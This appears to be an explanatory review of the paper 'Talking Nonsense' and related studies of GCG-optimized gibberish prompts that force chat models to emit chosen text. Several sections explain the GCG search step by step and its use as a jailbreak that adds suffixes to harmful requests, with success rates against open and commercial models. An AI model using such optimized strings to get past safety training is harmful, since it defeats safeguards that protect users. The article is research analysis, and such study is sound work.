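# "Talking Nonsense": Cherepanova and Zou's study of gibberish prompts that control language models

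## The paper and how it builds a nonsense prompt

*Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) studies prompts that read as nonsense to a person but make a chat model write a sentence that the researchers chose in advance. Cherepanova and Zou call these prompts LM Babel. A Babel prompt is a string of about 20 tokens (words, parts of words and symbols) found by a computer search. Similar strings became known in 2023 as a way to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Cherepanova and Zou mostly used harmless target sentences because they wanted to know why models respond to such strings.

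In one of their harmless examples, a Babel prompt makes the 7B version of LLaMA-2 produce text about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis. LLaMA-2 7B is a chat model from Meta with about seven billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. The prompt contains no readable request for a sentence about the avenue and no readable instruction to repeat one.

Language models handle human languages well, but Cherepanova and Zou ask, "do they also understand their own language that appears gibberish to us?" The answer depends largely on what "understand" means. The tokens in a Babel prompt may carry something like meaning for the model, so that a string about a street contains traces of streets and cities. Or the search may have found a combination of tokens that happens to push the model's calculations toward the right output without carrying any such meaning. A successful prompt is compatible with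 either explanation. Telling them apart requires looking at which sentences are easy to obtain, what the prompts contain and how much damage they can take and still work.

*How AI Models Learn to Read*, an article from NUS Computing at the National University of Singapore, describes later work by a researcher named Shieh, who argues that such strings are not accidental and that models can understand and even learn from them.

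Valeriia Cherepanova was a postdoctoral scientist in Amazon's AWS Responsible AI group when the paper came out in April 2024. Cherepanova started the job in September 2023, according to Cherepanova's *Curriculum Vitae*, just after a PhD in applied mathematics at the University of Maryland. Cherepanova had already worked with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. An earlier project, LowKey (2021), used them to protect social media users from facial recognition. The second author, James Zou, worked at both Amazon and Stanford University, whose *James Zou* page lists him as an associate professor of biomedical data science.

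James Zou is easy to confuse with Andy Zou, the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced the search algorithm. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that Andy Zou was a PhD student there at the time. The programme of *Red Teaming GenAI*, a December 2024 workshop on attacking AI systems to find their faults, lists James Zou and Cherepanova among the organizers and Andy Zou as the first invited speaker.

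### How a chat model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens. LLaMA-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and any text has to be converted into a sequence of them before the model can process it. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

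A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved in picking each token. Cherepanova and Zou ran their tests at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always leads to the same reply.

This procedure gives a probability for each possible next token whether the input is a well-formed question or a row of random tokens. A nonsense prompt will therefore always get some reply, and the open question is whether anyone can steer that reply.

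Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and then train it further on conversations so that it answers requests. This later stage usually includes safety training, which teaches the model to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Cherepanova and Zou call safety training "alignment", a word that has a much wider sense elsewhere in the field. Most of the requests used in safety training are readable. A Babel prompt is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on, so behavior learned from readable requests may not carry over to it.

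Chat software wraps the user's words in a template that marks where the user's turn starts and ends. The template often puts a system message first, such as an instruction to be helpful and avoid harm. The user controls only the text of their own turn, which is where the Babel prompt goes.

### The search for a prompt

Cherepanova and Zou found their prompts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Andy Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). GCG scores a prompt using the probability that the model would write the whole target text given that prompt. This is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The negative logarithm of the product is the loss, and a lower loss means a better prompt.

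In the 2024 study the search starts from 20 exclamation marks and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each of the 20 positions. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different token stood there, and it covers the whole vocabulary in one calculation.
2. For each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Create 256 candidate prompts. Each one is a copy of the current prompt with a single token swapped, at a random position, for a random token from that position's shortlist.
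4. Run the model on all 256 candidates, compute the actual loss of each and keep the best one as the new current prompt.

After 1,000 rounds the search stops.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient is only a rough guide. It estimates the effect of a tiny, smooth change to the input, but replacing an exclamation mark with a word is a jump, and the estimate can be badly off that far from the starting point. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then runs the model to choose among them. A 2020 method called AutoPrompt works in much the same way, except that it fixes on one position before comparing replacements, while GCG compares replacements across all positions at once.

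Computing the gradient requires access to the model's weights, so only people with that access can use the method. The study therefore used models that anyone can download.

A prompt has 20 tokens, each chosen from 32,000, so there are 32,000^20 possible prompts, or about 10^90. The search tests 256 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, about 256,000 in all, which is less than one in 10^84 of the possibilities. About 640,000 prompts differ from any given prompt by just one token, and each round tests roughly one in 2,500 of these. Cherepanova and Zou report that the search took about 100 hours of GPU time (time on the specialized chips that run such models) for 200 targets, or half an hour per target.

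When the search finds no working prompt for a sentence after 256,000 guided attempts, one may well exist among the prompts it didn't try. The study's success rates therefore depend on the search method and the number of attempts as well as the model, and a better search could raise them for the same model.

### From harmful suffixes to whole prompts

GCG began as a tool for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. In its best-known use, the algorithm leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of odd tokens after it. The search targets only the start of the model's answer, a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, on the theory that a model that has begun by agreeing will usually continue.

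Andy Zou and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring this indirect aim. A harmful question has many suitable answers, and forcing one exact wording may rule out others that the model would produce more readily. They also wanted a universal suffix that could work on many different requests, and a prompt fitted to one exact answer is useless for any other question.

The researchers used suffixes built on open models to get GPT-3.5 to comply with 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Claude 2 complied with 2.1%. The team had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the researchers were discussing their results on Meta's open model, and they were surprised when it worked.

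A Babel prompt contains no readable request. The search chooses all 20 tokens to make the model produce one exact text. This is a drawback for a jailbreaker, for the reasons just given, but it helps in a study of nonsense. If a readable question came first, nobody could tell how much of the reply was due to the question and how much to the gibberish. Without the question, the model receives only the gibberish and the chat template.

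Andy Zou and colleagues had already set the problem up this way in a smaller test, Harmful Strings, in which the optimized tokens made up the user's entire message and the model had to output an exact harmful text. They ran it on 100 strings and succeeded on 88% with Vicuna-7B and 57% with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou adopted this set-up, added harmless targets and analysed the prompts themselves, which the earlier team had little reason to do.

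| | Harmful Strings test, Zou and colleagues | Cherepanova and Zou |
|---|---|---|
| Target texts | 100 harmful strings | 800 texts, 600 of them from everyday sources |
| Tokens in the prompt | 20 | 20 in the standard set-up |
| Candidates per round | 512 | 256 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 |
| Candidates in total | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Chat template | Each model's default | Empty system message |
| Models | Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat, 7B and 13B |

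The total effort per target is the same in both, with fewer, larger rounds in 2023 and more, smaller rounds in 2024. The success rates are still not directly comparable because the strings and templates differ.

### Targets, models and measures

The 800 target texts come in four groups of 200. The first contains text from Wikipedia, and the second contains headlines from CC-News, a large collection of news articles from the web. The third comes from AESLC, a collection of emails by employees of the energy company Enron. The fourth contains harmful text from AdvBench, a benchmark that Andy Zou and colleagues built for their own tests. AdvBench's 500 harmful strings include threats, misinformation and dangerous suggestions, and they range from 3 to 44 tokens, with an average of 16.

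A safety-trained model has no reason to refuse to write a headline or a line from an office email. If the search fails on one of those, the cause must be something other than safety training, perhaps the text's length or unusual wording. The everyday groups therefore give a baseline for the harmful one. Without them, a low success rate on AdvBench could be mistaken for an effect of safety training when the strings were simply hard to produce.

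Cherepanova and Zou ran the search on LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna v1.3, each in 7B and 13B sizes. Academic researchers made Vicuna by training Meta's earlier LLaMA model on conversations with ChatGPT. All four models date from 2023 and are small and old by present standards, so the results can't be assumed to hold for chat models in general.

Cherepanova and Zou left the system message empty for every model, so no standing instruction to avoid harmful content could influence the output. This also makes the test somewhat unlike ordinary use, because a company that runs a chatbot would normally write a system message.

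The main measure of success is the exact match rate, which is the share of prompts for which the model's output contains the target text word for word. A paraphrase or an output with one wrong word counts as a failure. However, two of the printed examples that the paper marks as successful are not word-for-word matches.

An all-or-nothing measure cannot show how close a failed prompt came. For that the authors used conditional log-perplexity, the model's average surprise per token of the target when it has the prompt in front of it. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the n tokens of the target. Then

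log-perplexity(y | x) = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second target token after the prompt and the first target token. Apart from the division by n, this is the loss that GCG tries to reduce. The division makes it possible to compare a short target with a long one.

Suppose a target has two tokens, and that after some prompt the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39. It would be the same if the model had four equally likely options at each step. If a better prompt raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the log-perplexity drops to 0.16. If the model gave every target token a probability of 1, it would be 0.

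A prompt with lower log-perplexity is usually more likely to produce an exact match, but there are exceptions. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the two target tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.9, but another token has a probability of 0.5 in first place. The log-perplexity is 0.45, but the model starts with the wrong token and the attempt will probably fail. If both target tokens instead have a probability of 0.4 and no other token exceeds 0.3, the log-perplexity is about twice as high, at 0.92, but the model writes the target exactly.

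## How success depends on the target text, the prompt's length and the model

The search in *Talking Nonsense* found a working prompt for 43% of the targets, averaged over four models and four kinds of text. The rate ranged from 13% to 81% depending on the model and the kind of text. Each percentage below covers 200 targets, except for the averages.

| Model | Wikipedia | CC-News headlines | AESLC emails | AdvBench harmful text | Average |
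|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% | 55.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% | 56.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% | 36.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% | 24.5% |
| Average | 51.8% | 31.5% | 25.8% | 63.8% | 43.2% |

Harmful strings were the easiest to obtain from every model, followed by Wikipedia sentences, headlines and emails, except that headlines and emails tied for LLaMA2-13B. The four groups differ in other ways, such as subject and style, so the higher success rate for harmful strings does not by itself prove that safety training failed.

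Cherepanova and Zou also tried a looser measure that can count near misses. A separate model converted each target and each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an output counted as a success if the two lists were very similar (cosine similarity above 0.9). Most rates rose by less than 10 percentage points. The largest rise was for Vicuna-7B on Wikipedia, from 66% to 80%. Most outputs either matched the target perfectly or scored below 0.7, so close paraphrases were fairly rare.

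### The size and type of model

LLaMA2-13B was harder to control than LLaMA2-7B, with success rates 7 to 16 percentage points lower on all four datasets. The two Vicuna models were about equal, with the larger one slightly higher on Wikipedia and headlines and slightly lower on harmful strings. With 200 targets, chance can easily move a rate of 40% by 7 points in either direction, so the Vicuna differences don't mean much.

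Two model sizes in each of two families are too few to establish a scaling law, and other studies have found mixed results. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GCG for a wide range of goals, mostly against LLaMA-2 chat models. One short prompt meant to elicit a two-word insult worked every time on the 7B model, while a similar prompt for the 13B model worked 43% of the time. That fits the LLaMA result above, although it rests on one prompt per model. With a much longer prompt and a different target, however, the 70B model behaved much like the 7B one.

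For famous quotations, the effect of model size is reversed. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GCG to look for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. Their program starts with five tokens, removes one whenever the prompt works and adds five whenever it fails. They tested four open Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models produced more of the quotations from prompts shorter than the quotations themselves. Larger models memorize more of their training text, which may make familiar sentences easier to obtain even if unfamiliar ones become harder.

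Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's higher success rates come from its extensive training for helpfulness, which may make it more responsive to unusual inputs. They did not test this, and the two model families differ in other ways. Vicuna descends from the original LLaMA, not LLaMA-2, and Meta put the LLaMA-2 chat models through extensive safety training. Geiping and colleagues note that this training taught the 7B version to open its replies with an affirmation or a refusal. A gibberish prompt meant to produce a headline or a line from an email has to overcome that tendency at the first token, which could explain part of the gap even if helpfulness had no effect. One way to test their explanation would be to train one base model on different amounts of helpfulness data and run the same search on each version.

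### The length of the target

Short targets were much easier to elicit than long ones. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% with Vicuna-7B and below 10% with LLaMA2-7B.

Some decline is inevitable with an all-or-nothing measure, because a longer text offers more chances for a mistake. If 91% is the rate for an 8-token target and the chance of a mistake is the same at every token, a target three times as long should succeed 0.91³ of the time, or 75%. The same calculation for LLaMA2-7B gives 0.71³, or 36%. The actual rates for long targets are far lower, so the accumulation of independent mistakes can't fully explain the decline.

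One possible reason, according to Cherepanova and Zou, is that the prompt mainly steers the beginning of the reply and has less influence on the rest. When the model computes the first token of its reply, its input is only the prompt and the chat template. By the twentieth token, the input also includes the 19 tokens it has already generated.

A weakness of this explanation is that, if the reply has matched the target so far, those 19 tokens are the beginning of the target and usually help the model continue it. After "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in", a model needs little help from the prompt to write "Minneapolis".

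There is also some evidence that a prompt's influence need not fade quickly with distance. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the numbers that represent the input inside a model rather than the tokens themselves, which gives an attacker far more control. In a model with 70 million parameters, Fort put random tokens between the altered part of the input and the target. The attack was just as strong across 100 intervening tokens as with none, and weakened only gradually after that.

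If the same is true of ordinary prompts in larger models, distance doesn't explain why a 25-token target is difficult. More likely, 20 prompt tokens are too few to determine a target that long, in which case a longer prompt should help.

### The length of the prompt

Increasing the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2-7B's success rate from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia and from 29% to 47% on CC-News. Many of the failures in the main table were therefore due to the 20-token limit.

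The test does not show why the extra tokens help. Thirty positions allow far more possible prompts, so more of them may produce the target. They also give the search more places to make an improvement, which may keep it from getting stuck. The search method matters too. With the same model, GCG succeeded on 40% of the Wikipedia targets, while AutoPrompt, the older method, succeeded on 15%.

Geiping and colleagues used much longer prompts than Cherepanova and Zou. They tried to make the 7B LLaMA-2 chat model answer with a particular 15-digit number, which it would almost never do on its own. They left Meta's cautious system message in place, whereas Cherepanova and Zou used an empty one. A prompt of 256 tokens, or about 17 for each digit, produced the number every time.

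The team then varied the lengths of the number and the prompt. Longer numbers needed longer prompts, and the necessary prompt length may have grown faster than the length of the number. If so, the longest text a prompt can force from a model would be well short of the model's maximum input length. The results were too noisy to settle this, and a better search might change the relationship.

Geiping and colleagues connect their result to a 2023 theorem by Wolf and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a long enough prompt exists that will make it do so, though a search may fail to find that prompt.

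### How predictable the target is

The abstract of *Talking Nonsense* states that success depends on the target's perplexity as well as its length, but the evidence for perplexity is weaker than for length. Wikipedia and AdvBench had the lowest average perplexity and the highest success rates, while headlines and emails had higher perplexity and lower success rates. Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual targets, so the evidence rests on comparing four groups of text per model. These groups also differ in source, style and probably in how often similar text appeared in training, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

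Differences in target length may have hidden an effect of perplexity on success. Models tend to predict tokens less accurately at the start of a text, where they have little context, than later on. Short targets could therefore have high average perplexity and still be easy to obtain. Comparing targets of equal length would show whether perplexity has an effect of its own.

An earlier study found a similar mixture of results for single tokens. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to 10 tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely one to come next. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B:

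- The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the article.
- It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely.
- When the researchers picked targets from the whole range, from the most likely token to the least likely, the rate for Falcon-7B was 46%.

Likelihood therefore affected whether the search succeeded. But when it did succeed, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones, and some of the least likely needed prompts of four tokens or fewer. A model's initial probability for a text is thus a poor predictor of the result for any single target, though it is useful across a large group.

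When Cherepanova and Zou used strings of random tokens as targets, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time, the clearest sign that the kind of target matters. Random tokens are an extreme case, so this result does not show that a slightly more surprising headline is slightly harder to obtain.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the string it had to produce. They got the same result with sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. From this, the researchers concluded that if a shorter prompt can produce a text, the model has probably memorized that text. If so, Wikipedia's high rate in the main table might come partly from the models' familiarity with it.

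A later experiment weakened that conclusion. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) chose a 23-token sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 13B can't have memorized the sentence, because the model dates from 2023. GCG still found a 22-token prompt after which the model gave the sentence's tokens an average probability above 0.9. The prompt contains several words from the sentence, including "worst", "think" and "possible", which probably made the task easier.

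Cooper and colleagues also found a problem in how the earlier team's software checks for success. The software gives the model the correct target and tests whether each token is the most probable one given the tokens before it. This should give the same result as letting the model write freely, but the two calculations differ by tiny rounding errors, and the software stops searching as soon as a prompt barely works. In 16 runs, they found 11 cases where the software reported a success but the model did not reproduce the target when writing freely.

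This error can only add false successes, so the earlier team's failure to find short prompts for random strings still stands. Cherepanova and Zou checked whether the reply the model generated contained the target, so the error does not affect their success rates.

### A limit that no search can beat

A simple counting argument explains why failure is almost certain for long random targets. Cherepanova and Zou do not make this argument, though Fort starts from similar counts of possible inputs and outputs.

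Because each prompt leads to only one reply at temperature 0, the 32,000^20 possible prompts can produce at most 32,000^20 different replies. There are 32,000^n possible strings of n tokens. If n is greater than 20, the share of strings that can appear at the start of a reply is therefore at most

32,000^20 / 32,000^n = 1 / 32,000^(n − 20)

Even a perfect search would fail on nearly all random targets longer than the prompt. Prompts of 20 tokens can produce at most 1 in 32,000 of the possible 21-token strings, and about 1 in 3 × 10^22 of the 25-token strings. The exact match rate also counts a target that appears later in the reply, but a 500-token reply has fewer than 500 places where a 21-token string could begin, so the share is still below 1.6%.

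The argument sets no limit for random targets of 20 tokens or fewer, but those are difficult in practice too. Fort measured how many prompt tokens were needed to make the 70-million-parameter model produce random targets half of the time. One target token needed about 12 prompt tokens, two needed about 17 and four needed about 33. Fort's overall estimate was 8 prompt tokens for each target token. At that rate, a 20-token prompt would control only two or three random tokens. The figure may not apply to the models in the 2024 study, because Fort's model was tiny and the search was simpler than GCG. It is consistent, however, with the 2024 study's very low success rate on random strings.

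Ordinary sentences are different because they make up a very small share of all possible strings. *Talking Nonsense* reports that LLaMA2-7B's average negative log-probability on one set of short factual sentences was about 3.2 per token, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 24 equally likely tokens at each step rather than all 32,000 in its vocabulary. By this rough estimate, plausible sentences outnumber 20-token prompts only when the sentences are longer than about 65 tokens. But LLaMA2-7B's success rate was already below 10% for targets of more than 22 tokens, so counting alone can't explain the failures on long everyday sentences. Either the model's responses to gibberish cover plausible sentences very unevenly, or the search misses prompts that would work.

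### Gibberish compared with a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also compared Babel prompts with a natural prompt, "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target text. For each prompt, they calculated how unlikely the model was to produce the target, so lower values are better. They call these values perplexities, but they must be log-perplexities, because several are below 1, the minimum possible perplexity. Each cell gives the Babel prompt's value first and the natural prompt's second.

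| Model | Wikipedia | CC-News headlines | AESLC emails | AdvBench harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.20 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.68 / 0.26 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.60 / 1.90 | 0.82 / 1.92 | 1.02 / 2.30 | 0.48 / 2.50 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.53 / 1.57 | 0.83 / 1.59 | 1.19 / 1.68 | 0.45 / 2.19 |

For LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia, the log-perplexity of 0.60 after a 20-token gibberish ("Babel") prompt corresponds to an average probability of e^−0.60, or about 0.55, for each target token. The natural prompt's 1.9 corresponds to only about 0.15, even though that prompt contains the entire sentence and an instruction to repeat it. Babel prompts did better in all eight LLaMA comparisons, but the natural prompt did better in seven of the eight Vicuna comparisons. The exception was harmful text with the 7B model.

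Cherepanova and Zou again suggest that Vicuna's training for helpfulness may be responsible. The way LLaMA-2 begins its replies could also explain much of the difference. The log-perplexity calculation assumes that the target comes at the start of the reply. If the model would normally write "Sure!" or another short introduction first, the target's first token gets a very low probability, which raises the log-perplexity even if the model then repeats the sentence perfectly. Under the exact match rate, the same reply would count as a success. The comparison therefore does not show that LLaMA-2 is bad at repeating sentences.

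The Babel averages may also make the prompts look somewhat more effective than they were. *Talking Nonsense* refers to "successful" Babel prompts when it discusses this comparison, so the averages may leave out the targets where the search failed. The two LLaMA models have similar Babel averages, and on Wikipedia the 13B model's is slightly lower, even though its success rate was also 10 points lower. If the averages do include failures, the search brought the larger model just as close to the target on average but got it to produce the target less often.

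Above all, the comparison is between the best of about 256,000 candidates and a single natural wording that nobody had optimized. Another wording might have done much better. Cooper and colleagues used a more careful instruction, which told a newer model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, to repeat a passage word for word and "output only that text". The model copied 50-token Wikipedia passages exactly in about 70% of cases. A similar instruction would be a fairer test of LLaMA-2 because it discourages the model from adding an introduction before the sentence.

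## What the prompts contain and how easily they break

On average, a 20-token Babel prompt shares only about two tokens with its target. *Talking Nonsense* reports no clear link between the number of shared tokens and success (correlation 0.06, p = 0.09). However, this correlation doesn't account for target length. Longer targets offer more tokens to match but are harder to make the model produce, which could hide a benefit from sharing tokens.

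Counting exact matches also understates the resemblance, because "Wall" and "wall" are different tokens. One prompt made LLaMA2-7B write a headline about a crack in a wall at Manchester Airport. The prompt contains "Airport", "building", "remain", "crack", "Wall" and "Gate" among symbols and bits of code. It also contains "Liverpool" and "Gazette", which have no counterpart in the headline. After writing the headline, the model attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette, so those two words evidently kept their ordinary meaning within the nonsense string.

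Other tokens point to the kind of text the target came from. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki", "ipedia" or "Wikipedia", although the targets never do, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". The search had no information about where a target came from, so it must have picked these tokens because they made the target more likely. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompts exploit associations the models learned from their training data, which probably included Wikipedia and news sites. They did not check whether deleting "wiki" does more damage than deleting other tokens.

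### How the model represents the prompts

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. The last token's list reflects the whole prompt. Cherepanova and Zou collected that list for each of a set of successful Babel prompts, natural prompts and strings of random tokens, then used a method called UMAP to plot the lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together. In both LLaMA models, the three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters. In the Vicuna models, the Babel prompts lay between the natural and random ones.

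The gap between Babel and random prompts is the more interesting one, since both look like nonsense to a person. But this gap might only reflect differences in their tokens, such as the punctuation common in Babel prompts. Failed Babel prompts would be a better control than random strings because they come from the same search but don't work.

Prompts from AutoPrompt, the older search method, fell in the same cluster as those from GCG. The cluster is therefore not unique to GCG, but the two methods are closely related. AutoPrompt also succeeded much less often, so this comparison includes only about 30 of its prompts.

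Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found similar differences without relying on a map. In *Unnatural language processing*, they used AutoPrompt to find five-token strings that retrieve facts from two small models, such as which continent a place belongs to. On the larger model, the strings led to the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 29% for prompts written by people. The two kinds of prompt activated largely different units in the network, and a simple classifier could tell them apart at every layer.

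Kervadec and colleagues then looked at which words most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. Units typical of human prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, including many grammatical words such as "why" and "does". In the smaller model, units typical of machine-made prompts responded to programming terms and symbols. The researchers tentatively concluded that only natural prompts use a truly linguistic part of the network. They based this on very few units: 14 for human prompts and 4 for AutoPrompt strings in the smaller model, and 6 and 4 in the larger one. In the larger model, the units for AutoPrompt strings also responded to more regular words.

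A later experiment makes a separate mechanism for gibberish seem less likely. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined 17 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A classifier using only a few of a model's activations could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. The team then set the most distinctive activations to zero. If gibberish depended on a separate mechanism, this should have disrupted the optimized prompts more, but in most layers it disrupted both kinds about equally.

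### Whether the strings have any order

Cherepanova and Zou also looked for order in the prompts themselves, using two measures on prompts for LLaMA2-7B:

| | Babel | Random | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity of the prompt | 11.73 | 11.56 | 4.10 |
| Entropy | 13.08 | 13.35 | 12.06 |

The perplexities must again be log-perplexities. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a log-perplexity of 10.4, so LLaMA2-7B predicted the tokens of Babel and random prompts slightly worse than such a model would. By this measure, Babel prompts have no more order than random strings.

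The second measure seems to show some order. *Talking Nonsense* describes it as conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token Y when the token before it, X, is known:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / p(x)]

Cherepanova and Zou joined the prompts into one long text and estimated the probabilities from it. The value for Babel prompts is lower than for random strings but higher than for natural prompts, so they concluded that LM Babel has "a certain degree of order".

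The figures can't be conditional entropies as defined, however. Conditional entropy equals the entropy of pairs of neighbouring tokens minus the entropy of single tokens:

H(Y | X) = H(X, Y) − H(X)

With 800 prompts of 20 tokens, the text has at most 16,000 tokens and about as many pairs, so the entropy of the pairs cannot exceed log₂ 16,000, or 13.97 bits. For random prompts to have a conditional entropy of 13.35 bits, the entropy of single tokens would have to be 0.62 bits or less, which would require one token to make up most of the text. For 16,000 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the entropy of single tokens should be about 13.5 bits, which leaves less than half a bit for the conditional entropy. Using natural logarithms wouldn't explain the figure either, because even the entropy of the pairs would then be at most 9.7.

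The reported values look more like the entropy of single tokens or of pairs. Either would support only the weaker claim that Babel prompts are somewhat repetitive, reusing some tokens or pairs more than random strings do, which fits the frequent punctuation and "wiki". Single-token entropy doesn't measure order, since shuffling every prompt would leave it unchanged. The value for natural prompts is also low partly because they all begin with "Repeat this sentence:".

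In 2025, Melamed and colleagues directly measured single-token entropy on a scale where 1 means all tokens are equally common. For the Pythia-1.4B model, optimized prompts scored 0.93 and natural prompts scored 0.80. The optimized prompts also used more tokens that were rare in the training data. The team suggests models may have learned less about these rare tokens, which could give the tokens a stronger effect during the search.

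The prompts also look like nonsense for a statistical reason. GCG scores a prompt only by how likely it makes the target, and Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesPrompt* that this ignores how likely the prompt itself is as text. Unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, so a search that doesn't favor readable ones will usually end at an unreadable one. The researchers added the prompt's own probability to the score and used a different search, which made random edits to a plausible question. On 371 short question-and-answer pairs, this produced much more readable prompts that made the answer only slightly less likely than the original questions did. Gibberish is therefore unnecessary for that task, though a short answer is a less strict target than an exact sentence.

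### What happens when a few tokens change

Cherepanova and Zou tested how easily the prompts broke by making random changes to ones that had worked. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them, and removing or replacing two or more broke over 90%. Rearranging tokens did slightly less damage, but moving four or more still broke over 95%. In the introduction, they write that removing one token cuts the success rate to below 20%, but the figure in their results section implies only that it falls below 30%.

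Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts, but this deletes several tokens at once, so it does not show that punctuation matters more than other tokens. The Hennepin Avenue prompt, for example, has five separate clusters of punctuation marks. If a prompt has a 30% chance of surviving each random deletion, and the deletions act independently, it has a 2.7% chance of surviving three. Removing any three tokens would then break about as many prompts as removing the punctuation did. A fair test would compare removing the punctuation with removing the same number of words.

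Some of the fragility also comes from measuring success by exact match. If someone deletes a word from the sentence that a natural prompt asks the model to repeat, the model will probably repeat the sentence without that word, which would also count as a failure. *Talking Nonsense* doesn't test natural prompts this way, so its results alone can't show that gibberish is more fragile than ordinary language.

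Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did compare garbled and natural prompts. An "evil twin" is an optimized prompt that looks garbled but leads to nearly the same range of replies as a particular natural prompt. The researchers replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown token and measured how much the model's replies changed. The replies generally changed more for the evil twins than for the original prompts, which contradicted the team's expectation that many tokens could safely be ignored.

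Shuffling the word order disturbed the evil twins less than the original prompts in Pythia models and more in a Mistral model, with no clear difference in Vicuna-7B.

### Which tokens matter

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to contradict these findings. It found that 73.2% of optimized prompts contained at least one token that could be deleted without changing the output. The study used 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, a model trained only to continue text. A program tried deleting each token in turn, kept a deletion if the output stayed exactly the same, and repeated this until no further deletion worked. The prompts it shortened lost 2.6 tokens on average.

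The two results are consistent because one program searched for a harmless deletion and the other deleted at random. Most prompts can safely lose a particular token even though most random deletions break them. Across all 208 prompts, about 2 tokens in 10 were expendable, so a random deletion would hit a necessary token about 80% of the time. This is close to the failure rate of more than 70% for Babel prompts.

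Prompts for chat models may contain fewer unnecessary tokens. Only 27% of prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, could lose a token and still work, compared with 60% for the version without that training. When the researchers applied the same procedure to Wikipedia passages, Pythia-6.9B gave the same continuation after losing an average of 61% of the tokens, which also suggests that optimized prompts are more fragile than natural text.

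Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of 10,000 common ones. On average, about 300 of these replacements, or 3%, left the output unchanged, but the number varied greatly from token to token. Some tokens acted as fillers that the prompt needed but that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others had only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

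If the tokens carry meaning, changing one should sometimes change the output in a matching way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. Among these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the original token. This tendency is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the prompts worked only as indivisible codes.

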